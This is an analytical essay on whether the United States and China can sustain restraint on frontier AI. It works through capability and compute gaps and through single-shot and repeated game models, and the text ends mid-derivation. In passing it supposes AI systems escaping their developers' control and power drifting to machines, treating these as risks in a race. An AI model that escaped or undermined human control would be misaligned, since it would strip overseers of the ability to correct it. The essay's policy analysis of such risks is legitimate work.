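# Can the United States and China sustain restraint on frontier AI through repeated interaction and mutual visibility?

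## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are in training at a given time. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Both governments have voiced growing concern about the dangers, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), but both countries keep building stronger systems.

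The standard objection to restraint is that a country that slows down alone will fall behind its rival. It comes up whenever a strong Chinese model appears. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which seemed to match some of the best American systems at long tasks, while the Trump administration was still debating how to let Anthropic release two of its models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) covered the two events together. A month later the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported.

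People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and end up worse off than if both had held back. On this view, if China advances, America had better advance too, and if China stops, America can take the lead by advancing. The same reasoning applies to China, so an agreement between the two looks worthless.

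The United States and China choose whether to hold back every few months, and each can see a good deal of what the other builds. In the argument, the two countries choose only once, without seeing each other. Whether this difference changes the answer depends first on what "holding back" would involve.

### What holding back could mean

Restraint is any arrangement that keeps AI development below the pace or level an actor could reach. The arrangements under discussion differ greatly in how much each side gives up or risks. The least demanding is an exchange of incident warnings, in which a government or company tells its counterpart when an AI system has escaped its controls or when criminals have used one in an attack. This is strictly a preliminary to restraint, because nobody slows down. Giving a warning causes some embarrassment and may expose a weakness.

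Common tests before release would be a larger commitment. Developers in both countries would run the same tests, such as tests of skill at cyberattacks, and would withhold any model that failed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a partial precedent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests AI systems, examined the Chinese model jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Britain and the United States are allies, and Kimi K3 was already out, so its release did not depend on the result.

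A cap on training compute goes further. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. A cap would forbid any training run above an agreed size, or limit the total compute a country may use for training. The leader would give up its largest advantage, and each side would need a way to count the other's chips. In a full pause, nobody would train a system more capable than those that already exist. Milder versions include an agreed slower pace or a condition that a developer must meet before starting its next training run.

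Evidence that rivals can sustain the weaker forms of restraint doesn't show that they can sustain the stronger ones. As the commitments grow, a side gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word, and it loses more if the other cheats. Two rivals might swap warnings for years because they give up almost nothing by doing so, and that record would be a poor guide to whether either would leave its data centres idle. The same caution applies to official talks between Washington and Beijing, which were still at an early stage in autumn 2026. Evidence against the stronger forms doesn't rule out the weaker ones either, since rivals who could never trust each other with a pause might still manage common tests.

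### A single choice and a repeated one

Suppose each country can either hold back or advance, which gives four possible outcomes. The letters below stand for a country's payoff from each outcome, meaning how good that outcome is for it.

| What happens | Payoff | Rank in the prisoner's dilemma | Rank in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | C | 2nd | 1st |
| This side alone advances | T | 1st | 2nd |
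| Both race | R | 3rd | 3rd |
| This side alone holds back | S | 4th | 4th |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Advancing brings T instead of C if the rival holds back, and R instead of S if the rival also advances. Both sides therefore race and receive R. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, even though both would prefer the C they would receive if both held back.

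The stag hunt swaps the top two ranks, so each side now prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome. The name comes from a parable of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while any one of them can catch a rabbit alone. (In the parable the rabbit is worth the same whatever the others do, so T equals P. The table ranks T above P because a lone lead in AI is presumably worth more than a race.) Each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. The game therefore has two equilibria, and the players' beliefs about each other decide which one they reach.

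The usual objection, that a country that slows down alone falls behind, doesn't show that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. It implies that S, the payoff from restraint alone, is lower than R, the payoff from mutual restraint, but S comes last in both games. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that advancing alone be better than mutual restraint, and analysts disagree about whether it is.

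Babic and Wong, two academics at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026) that the stag hunt is the better analogy. In their version, the stag is partly the gain from commerce in AI and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation that starts when one side overestimates the threat from the other. They also point out that many people can use an AI model at once. Anyone can run DeepSeek's models, and OpenAI chose to block Chinese users. This is a fair point about the use of AI, but it does not really answer the fear behind the objection, which is about who builds a much stronger system first.

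The game described so far is played only once. In a repeated game, the same players choose in each round, and each can base its next move on what the other did before. Even if every round has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can be an equilibrium, because a side that breaches gets T for a while but then faces a rival that races. The simplest strategy that can sustain restraint in this way is the grim trigger, in which a side holds back until it sees the other breach, then races for good.

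Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium. The threat of retaliation also works only if the other side notices a breach while it can still respond. If a single breach could bring a decisive lead, so large that the other side could no longer punish the breach or catch up, the threat would not deter it. The present gap between the two countries therefore matters a great deal.

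### How far China trails in capability

Researchers often measure the capability gap by how many months ago American companies had a system as good as the best Chinese one today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many test results into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, though the newest models in the comparison date from December 2025.

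Epoch AI reports a shorter lag for the first months of 2026, averaging four months, but it measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, the figure is a rough guide to the national gap.

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, which NDTV did not mention. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later comparison, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. CAISI, the American agency, tested a wider range of tasks. In May it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and found that the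 gap was growing. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an independent index on which the gap had held fairly steady, and noted that CAISI probably has an agenda.

Even a lag given in months depends on how it is counted. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in strength. Counting from the release of the stronger American model understates the lag, and counting from the weaker one overstates it. The blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's models and measure the distance between the curves, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

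Some measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. That percentage comes from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. By the usual formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would choose the American model's answer about 56% of the time. *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, published by Mint in October, reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on another set of tests, LiveBench, down from 9% in May.

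The choice of tests explains part of this. In late October, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, rebuilt its index so that 60% of the weight is on tests with private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot easily train for. It also gave more weight to practical tasks. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which trailed by 3% on LiveBench, scored 32 on the new index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

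The gap between Kimi K3 and American models also depends on the task. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 took first place in July on a ranking of code for web interfaces, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics questions, where some American models came close to 90%. When the British and American institutes tested its skill at exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

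The gap has widened again in the newest measurement. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese model, at 47. A month earlier the leaders' scores were 58 and 46, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18, mostly because of a new American model. The article also mentions a projected gap of nine months if American companies manage to curb distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Taking these measures together, half a year, give or take a few months, is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in late 2026. The lead is larger on hard private tests than on popular public ones.

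### How far China trails in compute

The American lead is much larger in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

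Chinese factories are far from making up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

China's share of AI computing power depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. But Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and at a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. Smugglers also brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, by Epoch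 AI's median estimate (the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of China's total compute.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque. Anyone enforcing a cap on compute would have to find chips that their owners hide and decide whose total should include a rented chip in Malaysia.

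The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has a 16-to-1 advantage in training compute but that Chinese models lag by only about 6.5 months, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported. The institute attributes the short lag mainly to distillation. According to Heffernan, it estimates that the same compute advantage would mean a lead of about 13 months without distillation. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, a charge Beijing has rejected.

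If China is six months behind, it would probably need longer than six months to catch up after an American halt. If the institute is right, part of China's pace comes from distilling American models, and a halt would leave no new ones to distil. Chinese developers would also have to make new advances themselves with a fraction of the compute. We can't work out from the published gaps how much longer they would need.

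### The players and the evidence

The table above shows two sides, but the real contest has many more players. The two governments can bind the companies on their soil, but the agencies within a government do not always act together. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and it is uncertain whether Commerce will enforce it.

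The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others include Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. If he is right, an agreement among today's leading companies might soon leave out the most important ones, and the Chinese government would have to hold newcomers to it.

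Third countries matter because much of the AI hardware passes through them. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, and data centres in Southeast Asia rent capacity to Chinese developers. These countries could help monitor an agreement, or be places where it is violated. Babic and Wong also expect middle powers such as Saudi Arabia, France and India to gain bargaining power of their own.

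Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the United States and China could both exercise restraint, and each has a weakness. Formal models start from assumed payoffs and can show that restraint is possible under certain conditions, but not whether those conditions hold. Laboratory experiments show how people actually play such games, but usually for small sums. War games involve experts or officials, but the crises are invented.

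The history of arms control shows how real states behaved with a great deal at stake, though their weapons were easier to count than software is. Technical studies of verification estimate what each country could see of the other's chips and data centres. In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. Surveys and public statements are evidence of those beliefs, but leaders have reasons not to be fully candid in public. The most direct evidence is what companies and governments have done up to late 2026, although there are few cases and a company may delay a model for commercial reasons.

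## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma? Models of a single choice

Suppose that the United States and China had to choose only once, at the same moment, whether to hold back. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma if each preferred advancing alone (T) to mutual restraint (C), and in a stag hunt if each preferred mutual restraint. Warnings that an all-out race (R) would be terrible for everyone don't settle which game it is, because they show only that C is better than R, which is true in both.

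Early formal work on AI races did not compare T and C. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams that each decide how much care to take while building a powerful AI system. If the winner's system is safe, the winner gets the full prize and the others get less, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other. If it is unsafe, everyone gets nothing. The three authors asked how the risk of disaster changes with the teams' skill, their hostility and what they know about one another. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that this model doesn't explain why anyone would invest in the race in the first place.

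### RAND's model

In a paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham and colleagues present their own model of the decision to race. Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. One of them will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. AGI arrives even if both choose the baseline, so restraint in this model means a slower, more careful pace rather than a pause.

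The country that gets there first receives a payoff A, which covers such things as new markets and military advantage. The other country receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI that its rival has built. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. And if either country accelerates, both pay a cost k, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI or a war between great powers. (RAND writes this cost as c, which is easy to confuse with C.) The four payoffs are then:

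- C = ½A + ½B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − k
- R = ½A + ½B − k
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − k

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from ½ to 1 − x. The gain is worth (½ − x)(A − B), the increase in its chance multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If that gain is larger than k, T is better than C and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If k is larger, C is better than T and they are in a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game.

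As an invented example, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is ¼. Accelerating alone then gains ¼ × 8 = 2. With a cost of 1, the payoffs are C = 6, T = 7, R = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 3, they are C = 6, T = 5, R = 3 and S = 1, which is a stag hunt.

Racing is an equilibrium in both cases. Once the rival accelerates, a country suffers k whatever it does, so it may as well improve its chance of coming first. Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that, for a similar reason, even a very high risk of catastrophe doesn't stop the race. A catastrophe would hit both countries whoever caused it, so the harm drops out of the comparison between moving first and moving second. This is right for a government that is sure someone will build the system anyway. But restraint isn't necessarily hopeless, because in RAND's model neither country suffers k if both hold back.

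The model also assumes that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. If a second racer added enough danger of its own, holding back would be the better reply even to a rival that raced. (With the invented numbers, the extra cost would have to be more than 2.)

They also mention that coming second may have advantages. Chinese developers have apparently kept their lag short partly by distilling American models, so second place has been fairly comfortable so far. But if the first AGI brought a decisive lead, B would be very low, and the larger difference between A and B would push the countries back towards a prisoner's dilemma.

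### Reasons to think that advancing alone is a bad idea

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing make a race self-defeating. They accept the view of racing's advocates that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

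Their first reason is that a rival who sees a decisive lead coming has good grounds to attack the project before it is finished, especially if the new system might cancel out the rival's nuclear deterrent. Good security doesn't remove this danger, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to use force. The second reason is that the builder could lose control of the system, which would be powerful enough to overwhelm its own country as well as every army. A decisive lead probably requires a sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Finally, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race might end American democracy.

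Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a country that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table has to be read with the column player's payoff first, or it contradicts their text.)

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes a decisive lead and ignores the risks that come with it. But the authors take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and the gap between 10 and 2 is based on judgement rather than measurement. A government that expected to keep its project secret, or thought no one would dare attack a nuclear power, would set T much higher.

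In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar view, partly because they doubt the decisive lead that Katzke and Futerman assume. They begin with payoffs that fit the case for racing (C = 3, T = 4, R = 2 and S = 0). They then lower R to 1, arguing that a race brings several separate dangers, including misuse, preventive war and a slow transfer of power to machines, and that solving the technical problem of control would remove only one of them. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma because T and C are unchanged.

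They then argue that a very advanced system might dominate today's AI but not a rival who is only slightly behind. The rival could also steal the trained model, or sabotage or bomb the data centres. They conclude that a decisive lead is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, and lower T to 3, equal to C. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the rival does).

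The claim is right, strictly speaking, but a tie is a weak basis for restraint. With these payoffs, a government does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt about the rival would therefore be enough to tip it towards racing. The paper asks readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact figures, but the tie is part of that order. A footnote adds that some of the risks may be worse than a rival's decisive lead, which would strengthen the paper's case.

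*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the online forum LessWrong, makes the strongest claim for the stag hunt with the simplest model. Mutual restraint in this model means that neither side builds superintelligence, and both get zero. If someone does build it, the system escapes control with probability p, and everyone gets −D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses. Advancing alone beats mutual restraint only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so the game becomes a stag hunt once p is above W / (W + D). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

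This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, because nobody loses if both sides halt. In RAND's model it does, because two careful countries still end up with a winner and a loser, and each can improve its odds by cheating. A pause that both sides trusted would therefore remove one motive for cheating that a slowdown leaves in place, which is to avoid losing. However, a country that cheated on the pause could take the whole prize.

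The essay's weak point is the ratio of D to W. Governments may not consider human extinction 99 times as bad as victory is good, and a leader who expected AI to cure ageing, say, might value victory very highly. At a low enough p, the problem can be worse than a prisoner's dilemma. If winning is better than losing is bad, both sides may prefer an open race to mutual restraint, and then neither would want an agreement.

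Babic and Wong describe a stag hunt but don't give its payoffs. They say some economists use the name for any situation in which people can share a good but its owner can exclude others, as with AI models. The United States and China can't share a decisive lead, so this definition doesn't cover the case that worries advocates of racing.

### A worked example

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives payoff formulas that show how small a change can turn one game into the other. In its example, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. Each expects half of that control if both race or both hold back, but a country that races alone gets all of it. Racing costs 0.8 and holding back costs 0.2. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. A country's payoff is the value it expects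 multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus its costs.

| Payoff | Calculation | Lone racer's risk 20% | Lone racer's risk 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (both hold back) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| T (this side alone advances) | (1 − risk) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.45 |
| R (both race) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| S (this side alone holds back) | (1 − risk) × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

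With a risk of 20%, T is the highest payoff and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma throughout the paper to work out how much monitoring an agreement needs. The 35% column is not in the paper. Putting that higher risk into the same formulas makes the game a stag hunt, and the switch happens at 34%. All these inputs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control.

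Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it is for one country to race while the other holds back. In RAND's model and in the LessWrong essay, one racer creates as much danger as two. Gan assumes that a lone racer creates half as much risk as two, and so gets a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone racer created as much risk as two in Gan's example, that risk would be 40%, T would be only 2.2, and the game would be a stag hunt by a clear margin.

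Which assumption is better depends on where the danger comes from. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to control a very capable system, a country that races alone still faces most of the danger. If the main problem is haste, a lone racer is safer because it can slow down near the end without fear of being overtaken. Katzke and Futerman describe dangers that are partly of the first kind, though they also expect competition to make control harder. We don't know how much of the danger comes from each source, and the balance may change as safety research advances.

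The size of the prize matters as well. If the lone racer's risk stays at 35% but the value of control rises from 4 to 5, T becomes 3.1 and C only 2.95, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Someone who believes in a decisive lead and thinks the risk is modest can therefore rationally see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for an American race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman quote him as writing that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope of an international treaty on safety "fanciful".

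### How sure each side would have to be

Even in a stag hunt, a government holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will. Compared with racing, a government that holds back gains C − T if its rival also holds back, and loses R − S if its rival races. It should hold back if the probability of the rival's restraint is greater than (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

| Payoffs | C − T | R − S | Confidence needed |
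|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Gan's formulas, lone racer's risk 40% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Gan's formulas, lone racer's risk 35% | 0.05 | 0.55 | 92% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after lowering T | 0 | 1 | 100% |

These numbers come from applying the formula to each set of payoffs, and they differ widely even though the first three are clearly stag hunts. If the risk from a lone racer is 35%, a government that was 90% sure its rival would hold back would still race.

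Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. Their conclusion holds only if a lone advance is clearly bad for the country that makes it. If T, the payoff from a lone advance, were 9.9 in their table instead of 2, mutual restraint would still be worth ten times as much as a mutual race, but each side would need to be 91% sure of the other's restraint to cooperate.

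One of their examples shows how demanding the condition can be. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of keeping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. They say that a state mainly concerned with survival would go ahead, since a 10% risk is smaller than a 20% one. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

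In the LessWrong model, fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it lowers S, the payoff from showing restraint while the other side races. A government therefore needs more confidence that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself.

A government's own conduct also affects its rival's confidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because racing persuades the rival that it needs to race, while refraining makes the rival less likely to start. That is plausible, but it depends on the rival reacting, which neither side can do in a model of a single simultaneous choice.

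### When the two sides see different games

RAND's model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and beliefs, and Abraham and colleagues list both assumptions among its limitations. If one government put the lone racer's risk at 20% and the other put it at 35%, then by Gan's formulas the first would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever the other did. The second would prefer mutual restraint. But if it understood the first government's reasoning, it would expect the first to race, leaving it a payoff of 1.0 for racing or 0.45 for holding back alone. It would therefore race too, and this is the only equilibrium.

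Polborn (2025) finds something similar in a model of competitors who value the prize differently. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria. So it wouldn't help much if only Washington or only Beijing became more cautious. Even a mistaken belief that the other government is reckless would be enough to keep a government racing, since each side acts on what it expects the other to do.

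Differences in position can have the same effect as differences in belief. The formulas above give each country half of the control if both hold back, but a pause today would freeze an American lead. Suppose America would keep 70% of the control and China 30%, again with a lone racer's risk of 35%. Mutual restraint is then worth 3.22 to America and 1.78 to China, while either would get 2.45 by advancing alone. America would therefore be in a stag hunt, while China would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A compute cap or a full pause might have to compensate the side that is behind, for example with a share in the benefits of American systems.

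This may overstate China's temptation. The formula for T assumes that a country that advances alone wins full control, but a country that starts from behind might not. In Gan's scenario, a follower that advanced throughout a 36-month pause would pass the paused leader, but the leader would then restart and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone were decisive, the follower would gain much less by breaking the pause than T suggests.

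Companies may race even when their governments would rather not. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. So companies' racing doesn't show that they think AGI is worth its risks, and it is even weaker evidence of what their governments prefer. A government in a stag hunt would have to restrain its own companies before it could offer restraint to another country.

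It is unclear whether more competitors make the race more dangerous. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms increases both the speed of development and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. In Polborn's earlier model, adding a second competitor creates the danger, but adding more reduces recklessness. We should be cautious about applying either result to a world with two governments and perhaps a dozen important developers.

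### What would settle it

The most important factor is how much danger a country faces when it advances alone. If the danger comes mainly from the technology itself, or if rivals would attack a project that threatened them, T is low and the stag hunt is the better description. If careful engineering can manage the danger once the pressure of competition is gone, T is high and the usual objection to restraint is sound. The second factor is whether a lead of the size either country could realistically get would be decisive. A six-month lead has not been decisive so far, but it might be if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly.

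Governments can act only on what they believe. In a single choice, restraint is an equilibrium only if each government believes that advancing alone would leave it worse off than mutual restraint, and is fairly sure that the other believes this too.

If either government thinks the risk is low and winning would be decisive, reassurance about its rival will not make it hold back in a game played once. It would need a reason to expect that cheating now will hurt it later.

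## When future dealings can sustain restraint: models of repeated play

A government that breaks its word this year has to deal with the same rival next year. Suppose the United States and China choose once a year whether to hold back. Each year brings the payoffs that Gan's formulas give when the lone racer's risk is 20%, which are C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. In a single choice these make a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. (Gan worked them out for one choice, and they include a risk of catastrophe that would end the game. Using them year after year ignores this, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

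### When the threat of a race is enough

The grim trigger's threat of a permanent race works only if a government cares enough about later years. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff now, and a payoff two years from now counts for 81%. Receiving C every year is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which equals C / (1 − δ).

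A country that breaches gets T in the first year. Its rival then races, so the country races as well and gets R in every later year. In total the breach is worth T + δR / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δR / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The top of the fraction is what a country gains in the year it cheats, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls once its rival starts racing. With the payoffs above, the fraction is 0.7 / 2.2, or 0.32. So for restraint to hold, a government needs to give next year only about a third as much weight as this year.

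This condition is fairly easy for a state to meet, though it may be hard for a leader who expects to lose office soon. The discount factor also has to account for the chance that there is no next round. A government that valued next year as highly as this one would still cheat if it saw only a 30% chance that the rivalry would continue in its present form.

Warnings about the dangers of an all-out race matter more in repeated play than in a single choice, because R, the payoff from a race, is now the punishment for cheating. If a race were only slightly worse than mutual restraint, with R at 2.3 instead of 1.0, sustaining restraint would require a discount factor of at least 0.78.

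Such threats can also support outcomes other than permanent restraint. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than the lowest its rivals could force on it. Abraham and colleagues cite a version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986. With the payoffs above, a rival can force a country's payoff no lower than 1.0, because the country can always race.

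Many patterns pass this test, including some that are poor, such as racing every second year, and some that are unequal. If America advanced alone one year in five and both countries held back in the other four, America would average 2.64 and China 2.12. China might accept this because it would still be much better off than in a race. We therefore can't use the folk theorem to predict whether two countries will achieve restraint or which of them will get the better terms.

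The theorem's assumptions also fit AI imperfectly. Its basic form assumes that payoffs stay the same from round to round, that each player sees what the others have done, and that play continues indefinitely or ends at an unknown time. But AI systems become more valuable as they improve, which changes the payoffs, and governments see only part of what their rivals are building.

The results of these models depend most on how the game is assumed to end. If both countries know which year is the last, neither can be punished for a breach in that year, so both race. Both can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by racing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A pause with a fixed end date has this weakness if both sides expect an unrestrained race afterwards. Restraint is easier to sustain because nobody knows when AI will become decisive, but a government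 that saw that moment approaching would have less and less reason to hold back. Restraint need not collapse this way in a stag hunt, where holding back is the best reply to a rival's restraint even in the last year.

### Tit-for-tat and the number of players

A player using the grim trigger never resumes cooperation after a perceived defection, so a single false alarm would start a permanent race. Under tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, a player cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He had invited game theorists and others to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament and then a second one with 62 entries.

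With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat requires slightly more patience than the grim trigger. A country that cheats once and then returns to restraint gets T followed by S, instead of C twice. It gains nothing by doing this if δ is at least (T − C) / (C − S), which is 0.7 / 1.9, or about 0.37. Unlike the grim trigger, tit-for-tat lets a country that regrets a breach end the punishment by holding back for a year while its rival races.

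Mistakes are still a problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players wrongly believes the other has cheated, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and this continues until one of them lets a breach pass. Two governments that often misread each other would need a more forgiving strategy, though too much forgiveness invites real cheating.

Tit-for-tat also never outscores the opponent it is facing. It won Axelrod's tournaments because it scored well with many different partners, while harsher strategies did badly against each other. It is therefore less attractive to a government that mainly wants to be ahead of one particular rival.

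Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied these ideas to relations between states in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). In their account, cooperation depends on the payoffs, the weight of the future and the number of players. The future weighs more heavily if states have long horizons, if the stakes are similar from one round to the next, and if each state learns quickly and reliably what the others have done. Having fewer players helps because a state can more easily identify a cheat and punish it without hurting everybody else. In a large group, each member may also leave the punishing to others.

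Having few players makes restraint easier to sustain. The contest between the United States and China meets that condition if the players are the two governments, but much less so if every developer is a player. Its uneven stakes make restraint harder to sustain. A country could keep its word for years while the gains from cheating were modest, then break it when a much more valuable system came within reach. A good record in the early rounds would be weak evidence that restraint would hold at that point.

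### A breach that nobody can punish

So far the rival has always been able to respond. Suppose instead that a breach gives the cheating country a permanent decisive lead with probability q. It then keeps receiving T every year, because its rival can no longer do anything about it. If the lead turns out not to be decisive, the rival races and both get R. The breach is now worth

T + δ[qT + (1 − q)R] / (1 − δ)

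and holding back is at least as good if

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

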